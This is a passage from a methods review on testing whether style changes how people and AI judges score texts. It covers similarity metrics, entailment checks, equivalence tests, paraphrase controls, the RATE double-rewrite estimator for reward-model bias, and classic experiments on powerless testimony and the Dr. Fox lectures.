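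Modern embedding models do more than count words, but they can still miss negation. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a negated version and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Across nine embedding models, the paraphrase's similarity to the original was between 0.82 and 0.95, and the negated version's was between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight models scored the negated version as closer, and one scored the two equally. In a larger test on pairs of sentences that people had rated as almost equivalent, the original was at least as close to its own negation as to its near-equivalent in about 23% of cases. Cao concludes that these models give topic and sentence structure more weight than negation. That makes sense for a search engine, because a page that denies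 a claim is still about the right subject.

Changes in certainty have a similarly small effect on similarity scores. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" with the same sentence saying that it "may very well be available". The similarity is 0.96, or 0.98 if one of the two is negated. Models trained to recognise paraphrases can have the same trouble. In a test from *Quirk or Palmer* (2022), one such model compared "My parents said I can go" with versions saying that the speaker might go, has permission to go or has the ability to go. It scored all three at 0.73 or higher for equivalence to the original. Retraining can help with a known weakness. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an embedding model trained on negated sentences, whose scores correlate at 0.72 with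 human ratings on a test set built around negation. However, training on negation may not help a model detect changes in certainty.

### How well the scores agree with people

Similarity scores became popular partly because they seemed to agree with human raters. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) reports a correlation of 0.57 between an early embedding score and people's ratings of 200 pairs, where 1 would mean that the two rank the pairs identically and 0 that they are unrelated. Later work did not settle which score is best. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) favours a measure of how far the words of one text must move in embedding space to become those of the other. According to *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2023), some researchers found that BLEU, a count of shared word sequences, agrees well with human ratings, and others found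 that it agrees poorly. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) reports that agreement with human ratings falls when only the best systems are compared. The scores are therefore least informative for experimenters, who normally use the best rewriter they can get.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, suspected that the test data had made similarity scores look more reliable than they were. A similarity score falls both when the style changes and when an error enters the content, since both make the texts less alike. This may do little harm on typical data, where successful rewrites tend to stay close to the original and failures drift away from it. The researchers therefore made 500 rewrites in which closeness to the original was not a sign of preserved content. For each original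 sentence, one rewrite changed the style heavily and kept the content, while the other changed the style lightly and contained a deliberate error. Three people rated how well each rewrite preserved the content.

| Method | Correlation with people, ordinary rewrites | Correlation with people, deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine similarity of sentences | 0.62 | 0.01 |
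| BERTScore (similarity of words in context) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B, told which style was requested | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Similarity scores do worse in the right-hand column than they do in practice, because Pauli and colleagues chose the combination most likely to make the scores fail. But a style experiment needs that same combination of a strong change in style and certainty about the content. On the ordinary rewrites, the prompted language model looked no better than the similarity scores, so an experimenter who had seen only the older data would have had no reason to switch to the model.

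Even the human ratings in this test use a looser standard than an argument experiment needs. One original headline is "President of China lunches with Brazilian President". The rewrite with the deliberate error has him lunching with the Brazilian first lady. The rewrite meant to preserve the content has the presidents "strengthen important ties over lunch", which adds a claim about what the lunch achieved. That may be acceptable when the task is to make a headline more positive, but in a persuasion experiment it would count as an added reason.

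### Two-way entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) gives a definition from the late 1990s under which two expressions are paraphrases if each entails the other. An experimenter can check this by asking a language model whether the rewrite must be true if the original is, and whether the original must be true if the rewrite is.

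Checking whether each version entails the other shows how a rewrite changed the content. If "Inspectors found cracks in two supports" becomes "Inspectors found cracks", the original entails the rewrite but the rewrite doesn't entail the original, so the rewrite has lost information. If "Road salt may have caused the cracks" becomes "Road salt caused the cracks", the entailment runs only from the rewrite to the original, so the rewrite has added to the claim. If a rewrite drops a "not", neither version entails the other.

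For arguments, the main gap in this check is that it doesn't detect added or missing steps if they follow from what the text has already said. A proof that omits a difficult step and the same proof with the step explained entail each other, because the explanation adds nothing that the starting assumptions don't already imply, but the explained version is a better argument. Two different proofs of the same theorem from the same axioms would also pass. Pairs such as "75% lean" and "25% fat" pass too, whatever readers infer from the choice between them. The model that answers the questions can also make mistakes, particularly with long texts in which only one clause has changed.

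### Claim-by-claim comparison

Splitting both versions into separate claims makes small changes easier to find. Suppose researchers ask a rewriter to make the bridge argument more urgent and get this version: "The city should close the Mill Street bridge at once. Inspectors found serious cracks in its supports, and the detour adds only six minutes, so drivers will hardly notice."

| Original | Rewrite | Result |
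|---|---|---|
| The city should close the bridge for repairs | The city should close the bridge at once | Purpose removed, deadline added |
| Inspectors found cracks in two supports | Inspectors found serious cracks in the supports | Number removed, severity added |
| The detour adds only six minutes | The detour adds only six minutes | Kept |
| | Drivers will hardly notice | New claim |

This pair might get a fairly high score on a single similarity rating, since the topic, the recommendation and most of the words are the same. But the table shows that only one claim kept its meaning, and the experimenter can send the other rows back for correction. The comparison should also cover the links between claims, since the rewriter may have dropped a "because".

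Researchers need to check separately whether a rewrite keeps the original's stated certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models simply to paraphrase 397 scientific findings. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across their rewriting tasks, most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and instructions to preserve it reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. To measure these changes, Belem and colleagues had another language model judge which of the two texts sounded more certain, without telling it which was the original. They ran every comparison in both orders and counted a difference only if the two answers agreed on its direction.

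The percentages include slight differences, and people also find certainty hard to judge. When 129 people compared 240 of the pairs, their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's judgments correlated with the average human judgment at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the tilt towards greater certainty means that a language model's "neutral" paraphrase, when used as a control, may sound slightly more confident than the original.

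### Human ratings and what an average hides

The most flexible but least exact check is to ask people how well a rewrite preserves the content. Raters can notice an insinuation that a program would miss, but they may skim, and they apply their own idea of what counts as the same. Readers in Younis and colleagues' study gave almost the same similarity ratings to restatements with added detail as to those without it.

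Researchers usually report the average rating, from which readers can learn little about individual pairs. In an experiment with emotional rewrites, for instance, the average rating for content was 4.5 out of 5. A set of 40 pairs would have that average if half were rated 4 and half were rated 5. It would also have that average if 35 pairs were rated 5 and five pairs were rated 1, which would mean that one rewrite in eight had badly altered the argument.

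A few pairs whose content differs can produce the whole effect that an experiment reports. Suppose 5% of confident rewrites add a reason that raises the judge's score by 2 points, and the other 95% leave the score unchanged. The average effect is 0.1 points, and none of it comes from confidence. A small sample can miss these pairs. If raters find nothing wrong in 40 randomly chosen pairs, the true share of mismatched pairs could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. If they find nothing wrong in 250 pairs, the limit falls to about 1.2%. Researchers should therefore report the worst ratings along with the average, and rerun the analysis without the pairs that failed.

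### The equivalence test

A small or noisy study can miss a large difference between the two versions. Researchers therefore can't conclude that the versions are equivalent just because their ratings show no statistically significant difference, though they often do. An equivalence test requires evidence that the difference is small. The researcher fixes a margin in advance, such as 0.30 points, and tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction.

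Suppose readers in two studies rate how clear the reasons are in two versions, and the average ratings differ by 0.08 points in each study. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would typically vary between samples, is 0.09 in one study and 0.20 in the other.

| | Standard error 0.09 | Standard error 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference divided by standard error (significant above 1.96) | 0.89, not significant | 0.40, not significant |
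| 90% confidence interval, 0.08 ± 1.645 × standard error | −0.07 to 0.23 | −0.25 to 0.41 |
| Does it lie entirely between −0.30 and 0.30? | Yes | No |
| Conclusion | Equivalent within the margin | Equivalence not shown |

Neither difference is significant, but only the more precise study shows equivalence. The 90% interval corresponds to two tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. A very large study can find a significant difference and still show equivalence. With a standard error of 0.03, the same 0.08-point difference would be real but too small to matter by the researcher's own standard.

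The result depends on that standard. A margin of 0.30 is hard to defend if a content difference of 0.2 could change the verdicts under study. The test also applies only to the average difference, so it can't rule out a few badly altered pairs.

### What the human ratings in *Inside the Unfair Judge* establish

For their verbosity and sentiment rewrites, Xu and colleagues had computer science graduate students compare 250 pairs each. Three students rated every pair for factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality, on a scale where 1 meant the rewrite was much worse, 3 equivalent and 5 much better. The eight averages ranged from 2.94 to 3.02, and all passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30.

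When ratings are averaged on a scale centred on "equivalent", however, a rewrite that improves one answer cancels out a rewrite that damages another. After the verbosity rewrite, 6.3% of the individual ratings for overall quality (about 47 of 750) were 1 or 2, enough for 15 bad pairs if all three raters agreed on them. The worked example about the forest also contains changes that people rating quality could easily miss. The longer version turns "the answer is (B)" into "the most appropriate answer in this case would be (B)", which sounds less certain. The shorter version drops "typically" from the claim that moss and trees are typically found in a forest. The scholarly version misuses the word "taxonomically" by saying moss and trees are "taxonomically" associated with a forest.

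One judge, Llama-3.1-8B, gave unedited answers an average score of 5.84. Changing the tone had little effect, with scholarly wording raising the score by 0.17 points and gloomy wording lowering it by 0.07. Adding words raised it by 0.16. Cutting words, which can easily remove a step or a qualification, had the largest effect, lowering the score by 0.60.

In the study, human raters and Llama differed most strikingly on the attached notes and citation marks. In a further round of ratings on the bandwagon, authority, diversity and refinement cues, human averages again stayed within 0.30 points of "equivalent", while Llama's scores for the unfavourable versions fell by 0.57 points (refinement) to 1.56 points (bandwagon). Xu and colleagues conclude that the model overreacts to information that competent people disregard.

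That may be right, but the two measurements are hard to compare. The students saw both versions side by side, so they could easily see that the prose was the same, and three of their four questions concerned facts, logic and completeness. The model saw one version and scored its quality out of ten. Xu and colleagues also do not specify whether the students rated the favourable notes, the unfavourable ones or a mixture, in which opposite reactions could cancel out. The model's drops also shrink with a stronger judge. Averaged over all seven unfavourable cues, scores fell by 0.85 points with Llama and by 0.36 with GPT-4.1. A fairer comparison would give people one version each and ask them for the same ten-point score. Even that would measure how judges respond to claims about an answer's origin and reception, and would reveal little about how they respond to its style.

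### Checking that the style did change

A rewriter can pass every content check by returning the original text, so researchers also need a manipulation check, which tests whether readers notice the intended change in style. They might ask one group of readers how confident the writer sounds in each version and have a separate group judge the argument, so that the question about confidence doesn't draw the judges' attention to tone.

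Rewrites that do well on a style check can do worse on a content check. Pauli and colleagues cite a set of restaurant and business reviews that systems had rewritten to change the sentiment. The more strongly a rewrite changed the sentiment, the less well it tended to preserve the content (a correlation of −0.34). An experimenter who discards every pair with a doubtful content rating may be left with the rewrites that changed least, and then find that style has no effect. Reporting the style and content ratings for the remaining pairs would reveal this.

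Readers should also rate attributes that were supposed to stay the same. If the confident version also seems better informed, the experimenter can't attribute a higher score to confidence alone. And if readers notice no difference in confidence, an unchanged verdict doesn't show how judges respond to it. Xu and colleagues asked their raters four questions, none of them about tone, so it is unclear how much of the near-zero effect of gloomy wording is due to judges' indifference to gloom and how much to rewrites that were barely gloomy.

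## Correcting for changes the rewriter was not asked to make

A rewrite can keep every claim and still differ from the original in more than its target attribute. Language models tidy as they rewrite. A model with instructions only to make an argument warmer in tone may also fix its typos, repair its grammar and even out its style. If the judge likes tidy prose, the score will rise even if the judge doesn't care about warmth. Comparing the original with its rewrite therefore measures a sum:

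difference in score = effect of the target attribute + effect of the off-target changes

Adding more pairs makes the sum more precise but does not separate its parts.

Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem by rewriting assistants' replies to reverse their sentiment and then rewriting them back. If the rewriter had changed only the sentiment, the scores should have returned to their original distribution, but they did not. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls perfect rewrites of this kind intractable and treats a language model's rewrites as approximations. Because the rewriter makes errors, researchers usually try to put the same errors on both sides of the comparison.

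### Comparing the rewrite with a paraphrase

Suppose the original bridge argument scores 6.1, the warm rewrite scores 6.5, and a control paraphrase that keeps the original's tone scores 6.3. Rewording alone explains 0.2 points of the warm version's 0.4-point gain, which leaves 0.2 points for warmth. One debate experiment regenerated speeches in new styles but not in a neutral one, so its results can't be corrected this way.

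The control can overturn a result. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed its answer on 14.1%, a difference that chance could explain. Without the paraphrase control, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

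Yang and colleagues then re-examined a study of medical triage, in which two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patient descriptions. Two kinds of edit swapped or removed the patient's gender, a third added hedges such as "maybe", and a fourth added expressive language, such as exclamations and words like "really". Only five of 120 statistical tests showed a larger effect than a paraphrase, and all five involved expressive language and the smaller model. With so few descriptions, the tests could have missed moderate effects of the other edits.

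Running the judge repeatedly on unchanged text is a weaker control than paraphrasing the text. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect was larger than the model's variation between runs. In 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase.

The paraphrase also has to change about as much of the text as the rewrite does. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens (words or parts of words) in a paraphrase from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on two of the three questions rose from 5–6% to 13–14%. They therefore matched the share of tokens changed in each paraphrase to the share changed in its edit, to within half a percentage point where they could. The two may still change different things. If the warm rewrite fixes every typo and the paraphrase rewords only sentences without typos, subtracting the paraphrase's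 gain from the rewrite's still attributes the effect of fixing typos to warmth.

A paraphrase that alters the meaning changes the verdict for a good reason, which makes the baseline too high and can hide a real effect of style. Using several paraphrasers helps to expose this. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), a study of the papers that language models cite, had several models paraphrase its input texts. Four sets of paraphrases gave nearly the same results as one another, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. Only two sets changed the results, and in both the paraphraser had shifted the meaning.

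### Rewriting in opposite directions

The experimenter can also make a warmer and a colder rewrite of the same original and compare them with each other. Suppose the original scores 6.1, the warm version 6.8 and the cold version 6.3. Both rewrites score higher than the original, the warm one by 0.7 points and the cold one by 0.2, which suggests that rewriting itself raises the score. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.5 points, and it excludes the effect of any tidying they share. If warmth raises the score as much as coldness lowers it, each changes the score by 0.25 points and the tidying adds 0.45.

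The 0.5 points are the difference between the cold and warm versions, so this design alone can't show how much warmth would help a neutral text. It also needs an original whose style can be shifted in either direction. A study of language-model reviewers uses the design on whole manuscripts.

Researchers can also rewrite some texts in one direction and other texts in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and swapped the gender in each one. They then asked the model Qwen3-32B for the person's profession. They coded swaps to female as +1 and swaps to male as −1, so any shift common to all the swaps cancels out. Making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.5. The model's answer changed only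 0.7 percentage points more often after a gender swap than after a paraphrase, so the rate of changed answers alone would have suggested almost no bias.

When the two directions start from different texts, the errors cancel only if both groups of originals are equally untidy. If the warm arguments contain more typos than the cold ones, the rewriter has more to fix when making warm arguments cold than when making cold arguments warm.

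### The double rewrite

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), avoids this problem by leaving the original's score out of the calculation. It has five steps:

1. Label each text according to whether it has the attribute.
2. Rewrite the text to reverse the attribute.
3. Rewrite the result to restore the attribute.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
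5. Average the differences over all the texts.

Let R(y) be the score of text y. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of y that has the attribute, and Re(y, 0) one that lacks it. The estimated effect for one text is

- for a text that has the attribute: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- for a text that lacks it: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

A single-rewrite estimate uses the original text in place of the double rewrite. The estimate is R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) for a text with the attribute and R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) for a text without it. In either method, the effect for texts with the attribute is the average over those texts, and likewise for texts without it. The overall effect weights the two averages by the number of texts in each group.

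Reber and colleagues illustrate the difference with film reviews. The attribute is whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. They added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that start with a vowel. One of these begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The rewriter, GPT-4o, changed the opening to "Great to see some of my favorite stars", which starts with a consonant, but it also fixed the typos. The second rewrite restored "It was great" and kept the corrected spelling.

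| Review | Original | Rewrite | Double rewrite | Effect by single rewrite | Effect by RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 |

Starting the first review with a vowel seems to lower its score by two points when measured with a single rewrite, but the whole drop is due to the typos. RATE compares two versions without typos and finds no effect. If these were the only two reviews, the average effect would be −1.0 with a single rewrite and −0.05 with RATE.

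GPT-4o made a different kind of error in the second review. It changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" so that the opening would start with a vowel, and the second rewrite changed this to "My ex-girlfriend". Both versions that RATE compares therefore describe an ex-girlfriend, so the error barely affects the result. A reader checking the rewrite for content equivalence should still reject it.

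### Why the errors cancel

RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the off-target changes do not depend on the direction of rewriting, so the rewriter is as likely to fix typos when it adds a vowel as when it removes one. The second is that these changes add to the score without interacting with the attribute, so a corrected typo is worth the same number of points in either version.

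Under the second assumption, the score is the sum of two parts. One part depends on the attribute and on features that the rewriter never touches, such as the topic. Call it s₁ with the attribute and s₀ without it. The other part depends on features that the rewriter may change, such as spelling. Call it v in the original and b, on average, in a rewritten text. The first assumption makes b the same in both directions. For a text that has the attribute, the two methods then give

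- single rewrite: (s₁ + v) − (s₀ + b) = (s₁ − s₀) − (b − v)
- RATE: (s₁ + b) − (s₀ + b) = s₁ − s₀

The term b − v is the gain from tidying. With a single rewrite, this gain lowers the attribute's estimated effect here and raises it for texts that started without the attribute. The two errors can offset each other if the groups are equally large and equally untidy, but in the typo example only one group was untidy, so they did not. RATE's errors cancel within each group, although the two rewrites of any single text may still differ by chance.

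The first assumption also requires that a second rewrite does not polish the text further. The double rewrite has gone through the model twice, while the text it is compared with has gone through only once. If each pass adds polish, each group's estimate still includes some of the second pass's gain, but with opposite signs in the two groups.

If the second assumption fails, RATE may measure the effect for the wrong kind of text. Suppose warmth adds half a point to tidy arguments and nothing to messy ones. RATE would estimate the effect at half a point even for a collection of messy arguments, because it compares only tidied versions. That estimate is wrong if the judge will score the messy originals, but the error matters less if the judge will score only text from language models.

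Reber and colleagues say there is no reason to expect in advance that imperfect rewrites will yield a causal estimate, but they prove that these assumptions are sufficient. The proof does not show whether a particular rewriter meets them.

### When the errors depend on direction

The first assumption can easily fail for length. A rewriter may add a reason to make an argument longer, or drop one to make it shorter. Suppose a judge gives 0.3 points for polish, 0.1 for extra words and 0.5 for an extra reason.

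| Version of a short argument | Polish | Extra words | Extra reason | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Longer rewrite | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| Shortened again | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 |

The single rewrite gives a length effect of 0.9 points and RATE gives 0.6, but the true effect of the extra words is only 0.1. RATE removes the effect of the polish, but its estimate still includes the effect of the reason. In general, if off-target features contribute b₁ after rewriting towards the attribute and b₀ after rewriting away from it, RATE estimates the true effect plus b₁ − b₀. A larger sample does not reduce the b₁ − b₀ error.

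In some of Reber and colleagues' samples, the second rewrite fails to restore what the first one removed. One question asks for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original answer lists five. The less helpful version reads "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When the rewriter had to make this helpful again, it added only a friendly opening and listed no songs. The original scores 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068, so the helpfulness effect is 0.043 by single rewrite and 0.009 by RATE. Here the single rewrite is closer to what a reader would mean by helpfulness, because RATE compares two useless answers.

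The double rewrite can also leave the attribute stronger than it was in the original. One original film review praises the film's craft but calls its story "a jumble of subplots" and recommends it only to people interested in India. After being rewritten as negative and then as positive again, the review calls the story "a rich tapestry of subplots" and recommends the film highly. Both versions are positive, but they make different claims, and RATE measures the effect of the more extreme one.

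Only checking the content can reveal errors like these. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), for example, had people check 320 pairs, each containing a research idea and its restyled version. For RATE, the check should compare the rewrite with the double rewrite, because the estimate uses the scores of those two texts.

### Tests in which the answer is known

To test RATE, Reber and colleagues set up cases in which they could predict the true effect. In the vowel experiment, they gradually increased the share of words with typos in the reviews that start with a vowel. As the typos increased, the estimated effect of starting with a vowel became more negative both when they compared the original reviews with each other and when they compared originals with single rewrites, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

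RATE worked even though the rewriter did not fix every typo, because the two rewritten texts had the same ones. In one sample review, the first rewrite corrected the opening sentence but left later errors such as "aMny ealry reviewers", and the second rewrite left them too. The original, first rewrite and second rewrite scored 0.0520, 0.0618 and 0.0620, which give an effect of −0.0098 by single rewrite and 0.0002 by RATE.

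Another experiment replaced the reward model with a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Its output should depend on sentiment and hardly at all on length. Reber and colleagues drew samples of about 9,000 reviews in which length and sentiment were more and more closely linked, until every long review was positive and every short one negative. Simply comparing long and short reviews gave a large estimated effect of length whenever the link was strong. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero throughout.

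A similar experiment estimated how helpfulness affects a reward model's scores as the helpful answers in the sample became more complex. The true effect was unknown, but it should not have changed with the mix of answers. The simple comparison's estimate grew, while RATE's stayed roughly constant.

These tests are good at detecting errors that come from the original texts, but less suited to detecting errors that depend on the direction of rewriting. If the rewriter adds a reason every time it lengthens a text, RATE's estimate will be equally wrong in every sample, so it will look stable. The sentiment classifier would not reveal the problem either, because an extra reason does not necessarily make a review more positive. A sharper test for arguments would check whether RATE reports an effect of length for a judge known to reward reasons and ignore length.

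### Results for reward models

Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to several reward models that scored well on a standard benchmark. RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than comparisons of ordinary texts did, and larger estimates of the effect of sentiment. They suggest that the "length bias" others had reported in reward models may be mainly an artifact of comparing ordinary texts.

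An answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching shows how this can happen. The short original scores 0.113, the longer rewrite 0.127 and the shortened double rewrite 0.138. Length seems to raise the score by 0.013 points when the longer rewrite is compared with the original, but to lower it by 0.011 when it is compared with the double rewrite. The original and the double rewrite are both short, yet the double rewrite scores 0.024 points more, so the rewriter's cleaner prose affected the score more than the difference in length did. Across eight randomly chosen examples from the same set of answers, the average effect of length is 0.019 when measured with a single rewrite and 0.002 when measured with RATE. Eight examples are too few for a firm estimate, but they show how much of a measured effect can come from the rewriter's tidying.

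The correction also changes how two reward models compare: FsfairX and a later model that the company NCSOFT designed to remove biases found in FsfairX, including length bias. RATE's estimates suggest that the later model reduced length bias less than it appears to in the simple comparison, and that it may have begun to penalise complexity.

Even if length has only a small effect on reward as measured by RATE, training against the reward model may still change the length of answers. A language model in training can lengthen its answers in any way that raises its reward, including by adding reasons. Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute affects the language models trained on its scores. The reward models in their study and the version of GPT-4o that did the rewriting date from 2024, so the sizes of the effects may not hold for current models.

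### Later uses of the method

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewrites to study length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They tested four reward models and three general language models, with 100 questions for each attribute. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of cases and the more structured one in 89.5%. The paper reports no single-rewrite results, so it applies RATE without testing whether the method improves the estimates.

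Their materials also contain errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite. In their sample pair for length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise: better heart health, stronger muscles and less stress. The long one adds new information about jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and a stress hormone. For vagueness, the instructions for the two directions are not opposites. The rewriter is asked to touch briefly on a wider range of topics to make an answer vaguer, but to go deeper into the most relevant topic to make it less vague. A judge who prefers the vague version may just value its coverage. The published instruction for undoing structure doesn't mention structure. It is a word-for-word copy of the instruction for undoing flattery, which asks for the removal of language that agrees with the user. If this is not just a printing error,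 the 89.5% is hard to interpret.

Newer methods borrow from the two-direction design. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses lengthening and shortening rewrites to find the pattern in a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to length. A separate training term captures whatever all the rewrites have in common, to keep the rewriter's habits out of the length pattern. *RewardExplainer* (2026) both adds and removes a given feature and aims to make each edit as small as possible. Two language models, one of which had made the edits, rated how well the edits left everything else unchanged in 50 pairs of answers.

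*VoirDire*, which uses rewrites to make panels of model judges less sensitive to style, still compares each original with a single rewrite. Some off-target changes are less harmful for this purpose. If a rewrite meant to change the formatting also fixes typos, the method learns to discount the effect of both on the judges, which matters less because both are presentation. A rewrite that drops a reason does more damage, because the method then learns to discount an effect of content. *VoirDire* discards rewrites that fail automatic checks, and its mathematical analysis requires the remaining errors to be small compared with the effect of style on the judges.

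## Experiments with human readers

Researchers tested how style affects people's judgments decades before language models could rewrite a text. Actors, lecturers and editors produced the different versions, and few experimenters checked the content as closely as later ones have. When interpreting each result, it therefore matters whether the version people preferred also gave them more information or was only easier to follow.

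### Testimony in two speaking styles

In the summer of 1974, researchers recorded every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina. Their more than 150 hours of tape contained a style of speaking most common among poor and uneducated witnesses. In *The Power of Language* (1978), Conley, O'Barr and Lind call this style "powerless". It includes hedges ("sort of"), hesitations ("uh"), polite forms ("sir"), a questioning tone, and so many intensifiers ("very", "definitely") that they lose their force. Expert witnesses and educated professionals used few of these features, and the researchers call their style "powerful".

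To find out how listeners react to the two styles, the researchers took a woman's powerless testimony from a manslaughter trial and had a female and a male actor each record it twice, once as given and once without most of the powerless features. They told 96 undergraduates that a family was suing for damages over the death of a critically ill patient after a car and an ambulance collided, and that the witness was a friend who had been riding in the ambulance. Each student heard one of the four tapes and rated the witness from −5 to +5.

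| How far was the witness... | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| convincing? | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| telling the truth? | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| competent? | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| intelligent? | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| trustworthy? | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

The powerful version scored higher on every question, by 1.35 to 2.80 points. Nine of the ten differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, and the tenth (how convincing the woman was) narrowly missed it.

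These are large differences, but the two versions differ in content as well as style. Conley and colleagues counted 22 hedges in the woman's powerless tape and 2 in the powerful one, 73 hesitations compared with 13, and 35 intensifiers compared with none. The powerless tape also runs for nine and a half minutes instead of seven and a half. The researchers hold that both tapes give exactly the same factual information, but in their sample answers one witness says she waited "twenty minutes" for the ambulance, and the other says it seems like it was about twenty minutes. When the lawyer asks if she knows her way around town, one says "Yes" and the other says "Yes, I guess I do." Hedging alters a claim, so a juror who relied less on the second witness's estimate would be responding partly to what she said. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of sounding hesitant and claiming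 less.

It also can't show whether the powerless style hurts women more than men. The researchers made the man's powerless tape milder, with 51 hesitations, because they thought the original witness's mannerisms would sound abnormal from a man. Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr (1978), working in the same research programme, presented testimony both in writing and on tape and found that some reactions depended on the combination of medium and the witness's sex. Results from speech may therefore not apply to written debates.

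Later experimenters tested features of the style separately, including hesitations and hedges. The distinction matters because a hedge such as "I think" makes a claim, unlike "uh". *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) reports that speakers in a simulated trial seemed most authoritative and attractive when they used few of either, and that both features affected how guilty listeners thought the defendant was. *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* reports that the effect of hedges on a speaker's apparent authority depended on the speaker's expertise, as did the effect of hesitations on listeners' attitudes to the message. The effect of hesitations for one kind of speaker may therefore be a poor guide to their effect for another.

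Another experiment based on the Durham recordings shows that listeners can use a witness's style to judge competence. Some witnesses in the recordings told their story in long answers, and others gave it in fragments as the lawyer prompted them. Lind, Conley and colleagues (1978), in *Social Attributions and Conversation Style in Trial Testimony*, tested both forms on 82 undergraduates and 43 law students, using the testimony of a shop clerk who had been held up. Undergraduates rated the male witness's competence at 1.58 when he spoke at length and −0.29 when he spoke in fragments, but they rated the woman slightly higher when she spoke in fragments. Law students' ratings differed little for the man (0.45 and 0.00) but greatly for the woman (2.40 and 0.18).

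Conley and colleagues, who also report this experiment, think that listeners were guessing what the lawyer thought of the witness. A lawyer who lets a witness talk seems to trust her. That inference is reasonable in a real trial, but here the experimenters had decided who would talk at length. The fragmented version also gives listeners direct evidence about the witness, because the lawyer has to ask for facts that she volunteers in the other version. In the researchers' example, she says that she worked "from 7 to 3", and the lawyer has to ask whether that means seven in the morning.

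### The Dr. Fox lectures

In 1973, researchers introduced an actor to an audience as an authority named Dr. Fox. He gave an entertaining lecture with very little content, and the audience rated it highly. The researchers called the effect "educational seduction". Since they had no second lecture for comparison, they couldn't tell how much of the praise came from his delivery.

Later experimenters varied delivery and content separately. They recorded lectures that covered more or less of the material, each in an expressive and a flat version, and then gave students both a rating form and a test. This design can show whether delivery changes how well people notice content. In an early experiment of this kind, students rated the fuller lectures higher than the thin ones only when the delivery was flat. When the delivery was expressive, the amount covered hardly affected their ratings, although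 it did affect their test scores.

In this experiment, expressive delivery hid the difference in content between fuller and thinner lectures, which is worse for a judge than a fixed bonus for style. If expressive delivery added one point to every lecture's rating, the fuller of two expressive lectures would still be rated higher. But the same students also scored higher on the test after expressive lectures, so they had some reason to rate those lectures higher. An engaging lecturer may hold students' attention and teach them more of the same material.

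The meta-analysis *Educational Seduction* (Abrami, Leventhal and Perry, 1982) statistically combined the results of experiments that varied a lecturer's expressiveness and the amount of content in the lecture. Expressiveness had a substantial effect on students' ratings and a small one on how much they learned. The amount of content had a small effect on ratings and a substantial one on learning. A lecturer who wanted high ratings would therefore do better to work on delivery than on coverage.

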